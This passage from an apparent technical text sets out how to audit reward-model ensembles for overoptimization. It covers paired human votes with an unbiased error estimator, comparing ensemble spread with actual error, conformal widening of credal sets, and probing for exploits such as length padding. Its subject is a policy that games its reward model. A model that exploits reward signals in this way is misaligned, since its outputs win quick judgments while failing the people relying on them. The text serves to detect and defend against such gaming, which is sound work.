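A practical audit starts with responses the system will actually produce. For best-of-n, the developer can generate 64 candidates for each of 500 prompts and find the winner among the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. Because the larger groups include the smaller ones, differences between the results come from the amount of selection rather than from drawing new candidates. For a trained policy, the developer can save copies at several points in training.

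People who did not label the training data then compare each winner with an ordinary response from the starting policy, in random order. Two people should vote on each pair. If p is the predicted probability that a person prefers the winner, and Y₁ and Y₂ are the two votes, with 1 for the winner and 0 for the other response, the product

(p − Y₁)(p − Y₂)

has an expected value of (p − s)², where s is the share of all people who prefer the winner. This is the two-anchor idea applied to votes. Suppose that the ensemble predicts 0.7 and people are evenly split. The true squared error is 0.04, and the product averages 0.04. The squared difference from a single vote averages 0.29, because it includes the unpredictability of the vote itself. With 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the average product is about 0.009, so an error of this size would stand out clearly.

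The plan above takes 3,000 votes, or about 100 hours at two minutes each. This is far less work than the 100,000 pairs needed for a certificate, but it gives an estimate with a margin of error instead of a guarantee.

The same defect can mislead two voters, so the audit needs a second kind of check on at least some responses, such as running the code, verifying facts against sources, or giving an expert an hour instead of two minutes. If winning responses do well in quick votes and badly under the slower check, the problem lies in the human labels, and collecting more of them will not help.

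For each amount of selection, the developer should then compare the members' predicted win rates, the actual win rate and the average spread. If the spread grows along with the error, that is a good sign. If the error grows while the spread stays flat, as in the table of simulated winners, neither a spread penalty nor an abstention threshold will prevent the damage. It is then sensible to limit n or stop training at the last point where the actual win rate was within the range of the members' predictions.

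Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting spread against error for individual responses too, and looking closely at those with low spread and large error. A correlation coefficient can hide these cases if they are rare. They also suggest separating the results by task, prompt and response length, and the ensemble's initial score. If most of the low-spread errors are in very long answers, for example, the developer has probably found an exploit. Results for the same prompt are related, so the margins of error should be calculated with prompts, not responses, as the independent units.

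### Enlarging a set that fails

When the audit shows that the truth often lies outside the credal set, the developer can widen the set with a conformal radius based on votes about optimized responses. If each response's credal set describes the probability that people prefer it to the fallback, a single radius lowers every lower bound by the same amount, except where a bound reaches zero. Training on the new lower bounds would favour the same answers as before because the ranking hardly changes. The wider set is more useful for deciding when to abstain. For C, the members' lowest probability of beating the fallback is 0.77. A radius of 0.3 reduces this to 0.47, so a system that requires at least 0.5 will abstain. Separate radii for different tasks or response lengths can change the ranking, but each radius needs its own held-out votes.

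Another way to test an ensemble is to look for other reward models that fit the training data almost as well. Hofman and colleagues' method does this for a single classifier. They measured how often the resulting sets contained the annotators' distribution (coverage) and how wide the sets were. On a dataset of sentence pairs, the credal wrapper, which uses an ordinary ensemble, produced sets with only low coverage. The sets from Hofman and colleagues' method could reach almost any level of coverage, but they had to be wider to do so.

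A developer who suspects a particular exploit, such as writing longer answers to raise the score, could add t times the response's length to the reward and find the range of t for which the training data remain nearly as likely. This range will be wide if the training pairs seldom differ in length. The developer can then add the reward models at the two ends of the range to the ensemble, and their scores will differ on very long answers. This only works for exploits that somebody has thought of, which is another reason to study the errors the audit found where the ensemble's spread was low.

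The developer can also train new members on the audit's votes, adapting Halpern and colleagues' stepwise procedure to add members where the credal set misses the truth. It is unclear whether using spread to choose which responses to label would speed this up. Gleave and Irving found no benefit over random choice. In a trial by Afrin and Shihab with three pairs of training runs, choosing prompts with high disagreement raised a separate judge's score by 0.023, with an interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The sample has to include low-spread responses anyway, because errors that the members share are among them.

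After any such change, the developer needs fresh votes for the next test, because a set will fit the votes used to revise it. If the policy then trains against the enlarged ensemble, it will produce new kinds of response, and the developer has to repeat the audit on those.
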